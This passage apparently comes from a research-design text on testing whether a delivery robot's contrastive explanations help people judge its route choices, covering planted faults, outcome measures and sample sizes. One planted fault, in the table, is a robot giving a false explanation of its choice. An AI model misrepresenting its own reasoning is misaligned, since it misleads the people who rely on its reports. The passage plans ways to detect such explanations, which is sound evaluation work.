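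About half of the trips should contain a fault. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a simple version of this idea, in which people who weren't experts had to identify which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed. For the delivery robot, it would be worth planting several kinds of fault, because a contrastive explanation should help with some and not with others:

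| Fault | Example | What a contrastive explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priorities | The robot counts a collision as 10 points, but the person's price list has 3 | Help, because the figures show that B is better at 3 points |
| Wrong forecast | The robot expects 0.5 collisions in B, which is empty | Help anyone who can see B |
| Wrong address | Both corridors lead to the wrong office | Not help, because the fault is the same for A and B |
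| False explanation | The robot only checked B for people, but blames the private areas | Mislead people about new trips |

The wrong-address case gives the full trace a fair chance to perform best. For the false explanation, the most informative question is what the robot would do if B crossed fewer private areas but was still crowded. People who believed the explanation would wrongly predict that the robot would choose B. If the contrastive group does worse on this question than the group with no explanation, that loss counts against any gains elsewhere.

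The manager should choose one main measure before the test starts. The natural choice is the difference between how often people accept good trips and how often they accept bad ones. The same exclusion rules should apply to every group, and the analysis should account for each person giving several answers, as Sukkerd and colleagues do in their model.

If each person answered one question, each group would need about 150 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct. Asking each person about a dozen trips would reduce that number, though not to a twelfth, because someone who answers carefully about one trip tends to answer carefully about the others. An office won't have that many staff, so most of the testing would have to happen online, with a smaller trial in the corridor to check whether people stop and listen to the explanation.
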